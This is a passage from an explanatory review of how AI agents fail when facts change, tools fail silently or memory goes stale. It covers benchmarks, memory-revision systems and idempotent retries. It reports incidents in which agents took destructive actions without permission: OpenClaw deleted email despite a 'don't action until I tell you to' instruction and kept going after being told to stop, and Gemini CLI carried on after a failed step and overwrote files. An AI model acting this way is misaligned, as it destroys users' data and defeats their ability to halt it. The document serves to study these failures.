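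Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences against such gaps, using GPT-4o on their 66 tasks. They first had a model rewrite each request to encourage fresh checks, which reduced the number of plans containing a gap from 55 to 53. They suggest that the requests were already so specific that the planner had little room to do anything else. For the second defence, GPT-4o labelled in advance which pairs of tools could form a check followed by a use, and a monitor halted the agent when it was about to complete such a pair. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions but only 14% in the agent's own plans, because it had information about the tools but not about the user's request. The third defence combined the two tools into one operation, so that the model no longer ran between them. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

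With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 of 66 plans (83%) that had a gap. The most likely explanation is that it covers only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight is 12% of 66. If so, the improvement amounts to about three tasks, and the count left out most of the gaps. The study also doesn't test whether GPT-4o would notice a change if one happened.

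Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, introducing three kinds of change between planning and clicking. Some pages changed their layout, for example by opening a subscription pop-up over the intended link. Others changed their data, such as raising the price of a ticket from $500 to $700 when the agent was supposed to pay at most $600. The rest let something expire, such as a one-time password. Seven of the agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, select page elements by identity rather than screen position, so they passed all five layout cases. They still failed the other nine. When a price changes, for example, the agent can click the intended button even though it no longer has a reason to.

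We can infer less about the models from these failures than it might seem, because the model sees the page once, plans for perhaps ten seconds, and the framework then carries out the click without letting it look again. The purpose-built pages are also timed to change during this gap, so the results show that the agents have no protection against such changes but don't measure how often they fail this way on ordinary websites.

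Jiang and colleagues added a warning about page updates to the instructions of one agent, a sample program from OpenAI, but it made no measurable difference, and the agent still failed every kind of case. They then added software that recorded changes to the page while the agent was planning and cancelled the click if it found any. The failure did not recur in ten runs of each case, though a gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click. The software cancels the click for any change it records, whether a higher price or a refreshed advertisement. Every case in the test involved a harmful change, so the test did not measure how often the software would stop an agent needlessly.

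### When the agent does get an alert

The agents in these experiments received no alerts when something changed, whereas *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that receive alerts about important events. These agents operate a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, a calendar and shopping, and the phone's clock keeps running while the model thinks. The software inserts each alert into the agent's context before its next step. In one of the tasks that test adaptability, the agent has to arrange a property viewing with a friend and update the calendar if the friend replies with a different property or time.

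With both an alert and an instruction about what to do, the best model on these tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking, completed 42.1%. It completed 62.1% of the tasks that required only a long series of actions in the right order. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 40.4% of the first group and 69.2% of the second. The two groups contain different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the changes. The scores are also from 2025 and shouldn't be taken as a guide to current models. But they suggest that being told about a change isn't enough, because the agent still has to find and redo the parts of its plan that depended on the old facts.

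*STT-Arena* (2026) gives the agent no alert. Each task contains triggers that change the environment or remove a tool under certain conditions, and the agent starts with only the user's request. It can ask a simulated user to confirm a change, but only if it already suspects one. This makes the test closer to the clinic task, but it usefully adds cases where a tool is missing. An agent that calls a missing tool finds out at once that its plan has failed, whereas an agent that books the wrong clinic gets an ordinary confirmation.

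### Will more capable models solve this?

There is reason to expect agents to get better at noticing changes. On the same ten insurance claims, Opus 5 reread the policy every time and the smaller Sonnet 5 almost never did. Froger and colleagues expect that training on automatically scored tasks will eventually produce models that solve their benchmark. Kadu and colleagues suggest using their environments for such training, which would reward agents directly for acting on current facts, but haven't tried it.

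The same Opus 5 failed all 16 clinic bookings without help, which is one reason not to rely on agents to notice changes. Claude Fable 5.1 also failed all four of its unaided runs on an earlier version of the clinic task, although it completed the one control run, in which an unrelated session moved. Four exploratory runs can't establish a rate, but they show that a newer model can make the same mistake.

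More reasoning can even make things worse, because circumstances can change while the model thinks. Froger and colleagues ran GPT-5 at minimal, low and high reasoning settings. Its score on tasks requiring a long series of actions rose with each setting, from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, while its score on tasks with deadlines fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to zero. When the researchers stopped the clock while the model was thinking, the high setting scored 34.4% on the deadline tasks. At that setting, the model could work out what to do in about a third of them, but with the clock running it was always too late. Faster hardware would help, as would a model that stopped reasoning in time to act, but greater intelligence alone would not.

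Recent models also don't reliably use what they know. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested them on a puzzle where looking does harm, the reverse of the usual problem. The agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something, but it can't change anything it has read, so reading a trap record locks the fact it needs to change. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna played perfectly without this rule, but with it they read the trap record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. A one-sentence reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating it on every record removed most of them. In Zhang's view, the models are able to tell which fact a reading would lock, but they often don't think of it without a prompt beside every record. The puzzle is artificial, but this failure to apply an ability when it matters is familiar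 from the clinic.

Being more capable helps an agent least when nothing signals a problem. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on data services that returned faulty data without an error message. The data was wrong rather than old, but the agent's position is similar because bad data looks like good data. Without added protection, three GPT-5.6 models reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of the runs with a fault. Seven openly available models averaged 74.0%.

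Unlike a silent fault, a silent change will show up if the agent rereads the source. But the agent can't tell beforehand which sources have changed, so to catch every silent change it would have to reread all of them before every commit, and most of those reads would be unnecessary. Designers often tell agents not to do this. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a filing task whose instructions asked the agent to remember where each document went and to avoid redundant reads unless it found evidence that a destination was out of date. Before the seventh task in the series, one destination changed without notice. GPT-5.5's saved record was still wrong at that task. Two tasks later, GPT-5.5 checked again and corrected the record, then made five more deliveries without needing to recheck.

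## What happens when an agent's own memory is out of date?

The filing record that GPT-5.5 had to correct was a note it had written for itself. Agents keep records like this in three main places. The context holds the current conversation. Its space is limited, so on a long job the software has the model write a *summary* of the earlier work and then drops the original text. Engineers call this compaction. *Long-term memory* is a store outside the model where the agent saves facts and searches for them in later conversations.

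Long-term memories can stay wrong for months, and the agent often has no source to check them against. It can look up an order again, but if it remembers that a user lives in Seattle, only the user can confirm that, and the user may never mention moving. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that a stale memory can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the memory as expired. Their survey of 435 works found that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving such information than on governing or repairing it.

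### Why similarity search returns old facts

Agents commonly search long-term memory by similarity. The software turns the question and each stored sentence into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the sentences whose numbers are closest to the question's. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has stored "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, later, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". If someone asks which team Sagan plays for now, both sentences match about equally well, because similarity depends on what a sentence is about and both are about Sagan's team.

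Murshed tested this on 468 real facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020. Similarity search put an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions and the current one first for 46.4%. Moving the newer of the two closest results to the top raised the current version's share to 92.5%.

Reordering the results doesn't solve the problem, because the model reads several of them, not just the first. When Qwen2.5 14B answered from the top five results, reordering reduced its accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9%. GLM-4.6's accuracy rose only from 61.1% to 67.7%. To find out why, Murshed compared two memories that returned the same first result for every question. The first memory kept the old versions, which filled the lower-ranked results, and the second overwrote them. Qwen2.5 answered 32.7% of questions correctly from the first memory and 98.3% from the second. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 68.4%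 and 97.9%.

The models had no dates in these runs. When the year was displayed beside each fact, Qwen2.5 scored 98.3% from both memories and GLM-4.6 came within two points of doing equally well. Displaying dates is therefore an easy and effective fix, provided the dates are right and the memory system supplies them. Murshed tested two versions of Mem0, a widely used memory system, and neither returned a date of validity.

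However, a model may still use an outdated fact even when it knows the order of events. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When one statement gave the latest fact and the other three were unrelated, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B answered all 74 questions correctly. When the old version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, their scores fell to 44.6% and 87.8%, respectively, and in every new error the model chose the old value.

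The updates in this test were invented, which may explain why the models did worse than Murshed's. The statements first correctly give Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, then falsely give Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on its training and not the older entry. It might be much more likely to use a customer's new address.

Similarity search can also miss the update if it is worded differently. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), a standard similarity search found the relevant memory for 92.0% of direct questions but only 0.8% of questions that depended on it indirectly. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the memory, it handled 84.0% of the indirect questions, so the search was the main obstacle.

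*Fortunate Recall* (2026) estimates what stale results cost overall. Agents passed 75.8% of its tests when the search returned no harmful stale material and 6.0% when it did. If π is the share of searches that return such material, the pass rate is

0.758(1 − π) + 0.060π

Reducing π from 0.27 to 0.08 should therefore add about 13 points, close to the 12-point difference observed between two real systems. This estimate assumes that questions that bring up stale material are otherwise no harder than the rest.

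### A change that nobody announces

People rarely update an assistant as neatly as the sentences about Sagan do. In *STALE* (May 2026), Chao, Bai and colleagues built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one untrue without contradicting it outright. They placed both remarks in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), most of it about other things.

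Half the scenarios contain what Chao and colleagues call a co-referential conflict, where both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The rest contain a propagated conflict, where a change in one fact undermines another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The assistant should then stop planning bike rides, even though the second remark doesn't mention commuting.

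Each scenario comes with three questions, for a total of 1,200:

- *State resolution* asks directly whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still commutes by bike.
- *Premise resistance* takes the old fact for granted. It might ask for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- *Implicit policy adaptation* mentions neither remark. It might ask for a commuting plan for the week, which the assistant should base on the injury.

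The table gives the share of correct answers for selected systems, with co-referential conflicts before the slash and propagated conflicts after it.

| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
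| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of the existing systems, at 55.2%. This excludes CUPMem, which is a prototype that Chao and colleagues built themselves. They also tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M2.5, and the memory systems Zep, LiCoMemory, A-mem and mem-0. None of these scored above 22.4%.

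The plain models had both remarks in their context, so poor search doesn't explain their failures. LightMem, which does search, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the premise-resistance questions but still got 99.0% of those wrong. The trouble began when LightMem stored the new remark. It compared the remark with its three closest memories, which included the outdated one 60.5% of the time, but flagged only 3.3% of these outdated memories for an update. Both versions then remained in the store as if they were equally current.

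The premise-resistance scores call for some caution. If a user says today that they ride every day, that statement is more recent than the broken leg, so an assistant could reasonably conclude that the leg has healed. Mentioning the injury would still be better, but accepting the user's word is a less serious error than planning a bike commute unprompted.

### Revising memories when new evidence arrives

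CUPMem revises outdated memories, which LightMem mostly did not do. When a conversation ends, a model picks out anything that might change what the system has stored about the user. It also looks for older memories that the change could affect, including those on other subjects, since moving house may alter a commute. The model then decides whether to keep each of these memories, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. When the system later answers a question, it uses only active memories and rejects premises that it has marked as stale.

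With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from the first two kinds of question. On policy adaptation, CUPMem scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no special memory. Evidently, an agent can have the right belief and still ignore it when making plans.

*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) addresses this by checking the draft answer before the user sees it. Looking for outdated claims in the draft doesn't work well, because a list of weekend ideas can assume that the user lives in Seattle without mentioning the city. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it found the outdated assumption in 88% of state-resolution cases and all premise-resistance cases, but in only 38% of policy-adaptation cases. The paper's system, StateAuditor, therefore also lists the facts that have changed and checks whether the draft is consistent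 with each. It scored 73.6% on all 400 STALE scenarios, compared with 39.5% for the unchecked drafts from Claude Sonnet 5. A version that saw all three questions together scored 87.9%, but seeing them together gave it an unfair advantage over systems that answer them separately.

Scores have risen since May, but the later ones depend so heavily on the underlying model and the test set-up that they can't be used to rank the repairs. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only the propagated conflicts and recast them as an agent rejoining a team after an absence. Its method scored 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, but the best of the simpler methods already scored 70.3% in the same set-up. With models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, it scored 52.3% and 54.4%. CUPMem's results also vary widely. It scored 80.6% on a subset of propagated conflicts in *TRACE*'s tests, using about four times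 as many tokens as the TRACE method. But *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.7% on STALE for a version of CUPMem rebuilt with a different model.

### Tracking which memories depend on which

CUPMem has to guess which memories a change might affect. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead records the links between memories. In its example, an agent records that a hotel has rooms, concludes from this that the hotel is suitable, and decides to book it. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI marks the record as superseded, follows the links, and marks the conclusion as needing verification and the decision as historical only. Everything else stays active, including memories that resemble the hotel record but don't depend on it. Before answering a question, PACMI also checks whether the question is based on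 superseded information.

PACMI made three errors on 300 questions, while the best alternative made 29. Following the links seems to account for little of this advantage. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). By contrast, removing the check on the question's assumptions lowered accuracy from 99% to 83%. The test may have been too small to show the value of the links, because each case had only six memories and the new evidence nearly always reached the answering model anyway. Human annotators also supplied the links, which a deployed agent would have to find itself.

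StateGraph, a system that Wang, Zhao and colleagues built, tries to find conclusions that depend on outdated facts. Suppose an agent's memory records that a user is free on Friday afternoon. The agent has concluded that a 3 p.m. review is feasible and is about to schedule it when the user mentions a flight that afternoon. StateGraph tests each possible link between a fact and a conclusion with a counterfactual, in this case whether the review would still be feasible if the user were not free. If it would not, and nothing else supports the conclusion, StateGraph withdraws the conclusion and returns the pending action for replanning.

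Across 50 cases, StateGraph identified affected memories better than the rebuilt CUPMem. Its lead on F1, a score that penalises both missed memories and false alarms, was 6.9 points when the affected memory was one step from the change and 26.0 points when it was three or more steps away. We would expect this pattern if links matter most in long chains. But the researchers wrote the cases themselves, ran no significance tests and did not record how many runs they pooled. StateGraph's initial search also found only 62.5% of the true links, and on STALE it scored 52.0%, almost the same as the rebuilt CUPMem.

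### Settling conflicts by rule

All these systems rely on a model's judgement, which can vary from run to run and be hard to audit. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and the simplest is to keep the latest entry. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests a more careful set of rules that also uses no model. These rules made 67.8% fewer wrong overwrites than the latest-entry rule on a question-answering test and 45.3% fewer on a synthetic test of shared memory, partly because they left more conflicts undecided. On the conflicts they did decide, they were significantly more accurate only in the synthetic test.

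An agent should sometimes leave a conflict in its memory unresolved. In *MoM* (2026), two reports place the same object in different locations, and nothing indicates which is newer or more reliable, so trusting the latest entry would be right half the time. The *MoM* system instead keeps both reports until a later check resolves the conflict, then records the outcome once. It answered 97.9% of subsequent questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for a store that kept the raw reports and had the model reconcile them for each question. *LatticeMind* (2026) compares evidence and recency first and asks a model only to break ties.

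Rules work best for checking dates and sources. StateAuditor has a model propose that one fact has replaced another, with a quotation for each, then uses ordinary code to confirm that both quotations exist and that the new one is later. When Sun and He gave this code deliberately bad proposals, it rejected all 900 that had false quotations, reversed dates or similar faults. It accepted all 290 that had genuine sources and dates, even though the newer fact did not replace the older one.

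Even the latest-entry rule depends on recognising that two sentences concern the same fact. In Murshed's test, a rule that matched full names put the current fact first for 97.2% of questions. This fell to 16.9% when later sentences used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the Mexican politician Marcelo Ebrard. Matching names approximately, both when storing facts and when reading the question, raised it to 83.1%.

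### Why an agent may need its old memories

Deleting old facts keeps them from confusing the model, but it can also remove the right answer to a question about the past. A shop investigating a refund needs to know the limit that applied when the agent paid it, not today's limit. In the PACMI tests, a system that had a model rewrite memories in place answered only 42% of historical questions correctly, while PACMI, which kept the original text, answered all of them correctly. Some old facts also become true again. The cyclist's leg will probably heal, and an assistant that had erased the bike commute would have to learn about it again.

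Deletion also makes mistakes permanent. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model edits the stored facts closest to each new one. When Qwen2.5 made the decisions, it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new sentence didn't mention. For 13.3% of the facts tested, no version remained in the results.

It is safer to keep old memories and mark them as superseded, as long as the search uses the marks. Graphiti, another memory system, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts in Murshed's test, but its default search didn't use the marks and put the current fact first only 34.7% of the time. Ranking valid facts first raised this to 83.3%.

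### When a summary drops an instruction

Summaries make old information harder to recover because the original text is no longer in the model's context. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on tests of general recall. A summary can also make it unclear which information is current. When GLM-4.6 managed a memory system called LangMem, it merged successive versions of a fact into short histories. Qwen2.5 answered 61.3% of questions correctly from these histories, compared with 83.3% when it had managed the memory itself.

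In the best-known case, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her real email account on 23 February 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but the real inbox was much larger. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the context filled up and OpenClaw lost the instruction when it compressed the earlier text. It then began deleting email.

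Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post about the incident and describes her screenshots. In them, the agent runs a command to trash everything older than 15 February that is not on its keep list, while Yue asks what it is doing. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer running it. The extent of the damage is unclear. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted a large part of the inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt.

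The explanation is plausible, but it rests on Yue's account, and nobody has published a log of what the agent's context contained. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said yes and that it had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against the explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction. It is harder to explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop. She sent those messages after the instruction had supposedly disappeared, so either they did not reach the model while it was working or it ignored them.

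This is a borderline case of harm from degraded state. Yue had not authorised any deletions, so the agent exceeded its permission, as Kiro and the PocketOS agent did. But if her explanation is right, the agent was working from an incomplete copy of its instructions that no longer included that limit. It needed to reread Yue's original request rather than the inbox, because nothing suggests that its information about the emails was wrong. Even then, the agent would have had to choose to check. A mail tool that blocked deletions until Yue confirmed them would have enforced the limit regardless of what the summary left out.

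## What if the information is incomplete or wrong rather than old?

Rereading Yue's request could have helped OpenClaw because the request was intact. If a source is wrong or incomplete, an agent that checks it again will usually get the same answer with a newer timestamp. The timestamp shows when a system produced or delivered the answer, which has little to do with whether the answer is true.

### Fresh answers that mislead

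Many databases answer requests from replicas, which can lag behind the original just as a policy engine's copy can. An agent that reads a lagging replica gets an old value in a response stamped with the current time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) points out that this can happen immediately after the agent's own action, as when it pays an invoice, checks a replica, and finds the invoice still marked unpaid.

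A result can also be incomplete. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested 15 public research databases. When a request exceeded a service's limit on records per page, 6 of the 14 services that could be tested returned a shorter list and reported success. If a shop's order system did the same, an agent looking for an earlier refund might receive the first 100 records, find no refund, and issue a second one, although the first was record 140. An empty result is just as ambiguous, because the customer may have no refunds or the agent may have mistyped the customer number.

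Some services ignore any part of a request that they don't recognize. Ten of the 15 services ignored at least one filter with a plausible but wrong name and returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large. Three also dropped a filter if its value contained a typo. All of these responses had a success code.

Monitoring feeds have a similar weakness. If an agent sees no errors from a server for ten minutes, the server may be healthy or the feed may have stopped. Engineers can distinguish the two cases by having the server regularly send a "still here" message, so that a missing message serves as a warning. These messages don't help detect a faulty sensor, which can keep sending wrong readings regularly.

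### How well do agents recover from faulty tools?

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a test of how agents handle tool failures. Its 400 tasks chain together simulated tools for jobs such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and emailing the result. In each task, one tool may fail, either with an error message or silently, and the failure either clears after the first call or lasts. A silent failure returns a response in the right format with bad contents, such as a negative number of items in stock. The agent can recover by calling the tool again, switching to another tool or, if no alternative exists, stopping and reporting the problem.

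The table gives task completion rates, in percent, for four of the nine models. The figure before each slash is for ordinary instructions, and the one after it is for instructions that warned of tool failures and suggested how to respond.

| Model | No fault | Error message, clears | Error message, lasts | Silent, clears | Silent, lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 / 75.5 | 27.0 / 39.5 | 5.8 / 27.8 | 6.0 / 25.3 |
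| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3 | 59.8 / 65.3 | 30.0 / 42.5 | 6.8 / 43.3 | 9.0 / 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 / 44.3 | 22.8 / 25.3 | 9.5 / 9.3 | 7.3 / 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 / 48.8 | 18.8 / 24.0 | 3.3 / 9.5 | 2.3 / 6.0 |

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often an agent that met a fault responded to it correctly, whether or not it finished the task. With the warning, the nine models responded correctly to 81.4% of the temporary faults that came with an error message but only about 28% of the silent ones. For lasting faults, the figures were 38.1% and about 18%.

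An agent could spot many of the silent faults from the response alone, because they included physical impossibilities, missing fields and contradictions. The warning raised Gemini's score on temporary silent faults from 6.8% to 43.3%, so Gemini could evidently recognise many of them when warned. The warning made no difference to MiniMax. Zhu and colleagues argue that recovery is a separate skill that improves slowly as models grow. In their data, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 on recovery. That estimate comes from six openly available models, several from different companies, so it is weak evidence about how larger or newer models will perform.

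Other software can look for bad results on the agent's behalf. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, had a program learn regularities from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive. When a result broke a regularity, the program attached a warning and a list of other tools the agent could try. On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, this raised the average completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. Removing the list of tools eliminated the gain, and adding detail about the fault made no measurable difference. The program is also limited to the kinds of regularity it has learned. When Panthi and Abdelfattah tried faults modelled on Wu's incidents, it detected only 46% of those outside these kinds, and the agents completed no more tasks than before.

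A wrong number that looks normal is harder to catch, but sometimes arithmetic can expose it. SilentGuard, the system proposed in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, sends the same service two extra queries after each count. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 human samples, 30 of them from livers. The number of human liver samples plus the number of human samples from elsewhere should equal the number of human samples:

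30 + 90 = 120

If the service ignores the organ filter, it returns 120 for all three queries. Since 120 + 120 is not 120, at least one answer must be wrong.

Telling the agent about the failed check lowered the rate of wrong counts across the seven openly available models only from 74.0% to 70.1%. Allowing them to answer that the count "cannot be determined" reduced the rate to 18.2%, though it ranged from 0% to 59% between models. When SilentGuard withheld the suspect number, the rate fell to 1.7%, but the agents then mostly gave no answer, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The check therefore prevents most false reports but doesn't find the true count. Whether an agent should go ahead without the missing fact is a separate decision.

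Sending every request twice and using the second response completed 60.4% of tasks under ToolMaze's temporary silent faults, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. Repeating a request for information is usually harmless, but this method also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, which may cause harm.

### A timeout after the money has gone

Agents also repeat actions without meaning to, because a request can succeed and its confirmation get lost. For the 80 GBP refund, this would happen as follows:

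1. The agent asks the payment system to send 80 GBP.
2. The payment system sends it, so the effect has committed.
3. The confirmation is lost or delayed, and the agent's software reports a timeout.
4. The agent takes the timeout as a failure and sends the request again.
5. The payment system treats this as a new request and sends another 80 GBP.

Both requests pass the permission check because each is within the agent's limit. The agent's mistake after step 2 is to treat the timeout as evidence that no payment went out, when a timeout means only that no answer arrived in time.

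Mansoor and colleagues change step 4 by putting a layer of software between the agent and its tools. Before repeating an action, the software checks whether the intended result already exists. For the refund, it would look for a completed payment with the right order number and amount. A payment record alone isn't enough, because a system that failed halfway may have created the record without sending the money. If the payment exists, the software reports success. If the payment is definitely absent, it sends the request again. If the check is inconclusive, perhaps because the payment records are unavailable, it waits and checks again.

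The software also attaches an *idempotency key* to the request, a label that stays the same on every attempt. The payment system stores the key with the outcome of the first attempt. If a second request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored outcome and sends no money. This prevents a duplicate payment in two cases that checking first can miss. A lagging replica may not show the first payment yet, or the first request may still be on its way and arrive just after the check. Checking first still gives some protection when the receiving system doesn't support keys.

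The key has to identify the intended action correctly. Mansoor and colleagues calculate it as

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, contents of the request, time period)

where the hash turns these items into a short code. The software must save this code and reuse it. If it recalculates the code for a retry that falls in the next time period, or after the model has reworded the payment reference, the payment system will see a new label and pay again. Two genuine refunds with identical contents in the same period would have the opposite problem, because they would share a label and the customer would receive only one. A label tied to the specific refund request would avoid both errors.

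Mansoor and colleagues tested their layer in a simulation with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulation introduced timeouts, delayed updates, half-finished actions and conflicts at three rates. They ran each combination of task, rate and method 25 times, for 300 runs in total. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate effect, first for an agent that retried immediately and then for one that used the new layer.

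| Fault level | Chance of a timeout | Customer task | Invoice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 20% → 0% | 32% → 0% |
| Medium | 20% | 44% → 16% | 52% → 16% |
| High | 35% | 72% → 20% | 76% → 20% |

At the high level, the layer also raised the customer task's completion rate from 64% to 100%. The reductions in duplicates at that level are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005 and 0.0002), but the customer task's reductions at the two lower levels fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

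The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit over an ordinary agent, because the researchers told the baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. We also don't know how much the keys contributed. A separate run on the customer task compared the full layer with a version that checked but never retried. The simpler version completed about 80% of tasks with duplicates in 20% of runs, while the full layer completed 72% with duplicates in 28%. There were too few runs to establish that retrying is harmful, but the results suggest that most of the benefit came from checking. The remaining duplicates also need explaining, since a tool that honoured a stable key on every call should have produced none.

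The published procedure is also flawed because it reports failure when it runs out of attempts, even if the last check was inconclusive. Whoever receives that report may reasonably try the payment again, so it would be safer to report that the outcome is unknown.

### A folder that was never created

Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files in July 2025, reportedly because the agent treated a failed step as a success. According to Slashdot, the user was Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware who was experimenting with the coding agent. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, he asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new folder inside. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.

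The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Gupta reported that the agent's move commands then overwrote all but one of the files. This is plausible because Windows can treat a move to a folder that doesn't exist as a request to rename the file. The first file would take the intended folder's name, and each later file would replace the one before it.

The evidence comes from Gupta, who posted what the AI Incident Database calls a "purported record" of the full session. dev.ua's *I have completely and catastrophically failed you* relays a similar account from Ars Technica, but press reports based on Gupta's post don't independently confirm the record.

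If the account is right, narrower permissions would not have helped, because Gupta had asked the agent to move these files. The agent would have discovered the problem if it had listed the new folder before moving anything into it. Checking for the payment before a retry protects in the same way, because in both cases the agent looks for the result of its action instead of assuming it. A move command that refused to overwrite existing files would also have limited the loss.

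A later bug in OpenAI's coding tool Codex also involved a mistake about folders. In July 2026, Willison quoted Thibault Sottiaux's explanation for a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to redirect the HOME setting, which normally points to the user's own folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the user's folder by mistake. Most cases occurred with full access enabled and no sandbox, a restricted area that would have contained the damage.

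### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes are a much better documented case of an automatic system acting on false information. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both a system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS is conventional flight-control software, not AI.

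The US aviation regulator describes MCAS in its review of the MAX, FAA (2020). The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward, which made the control column feel too light at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS corrected this by automatically tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when the angle rose above a threshold while the pilot was flying manually with the flaps up. A single command could tilt the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.

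The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's investigators, identified nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. One was that relying on a single sensor made MCAS "vulnerable to erroneous input", as quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the sensor on the crashed aircraft was wrong by 21 degrees. A workshop had miscalibrated it during an earlier repair, and nobody noticed.

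The aircraft's computers checked the sensor data only for electrical faults. A sensor with intact wiring and a wrong calibration passed this check, so the computers labelled its readings "valid". The FAA calls such readings "valid erroneous" data. They were also up to date. The label meant only that the data had arrived properly, not that it was correct, like the success code from a database that has ignored a filter.

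MCAS then acted within its authority, but the limit applied to each command, not to their total. When the pilots raised the nose again with the electric switches on the control wheel and then released the switches, the system reset. If the false reading continued, MCAS issued another nose-down command five seconds later, regardless of the stabiliser's position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

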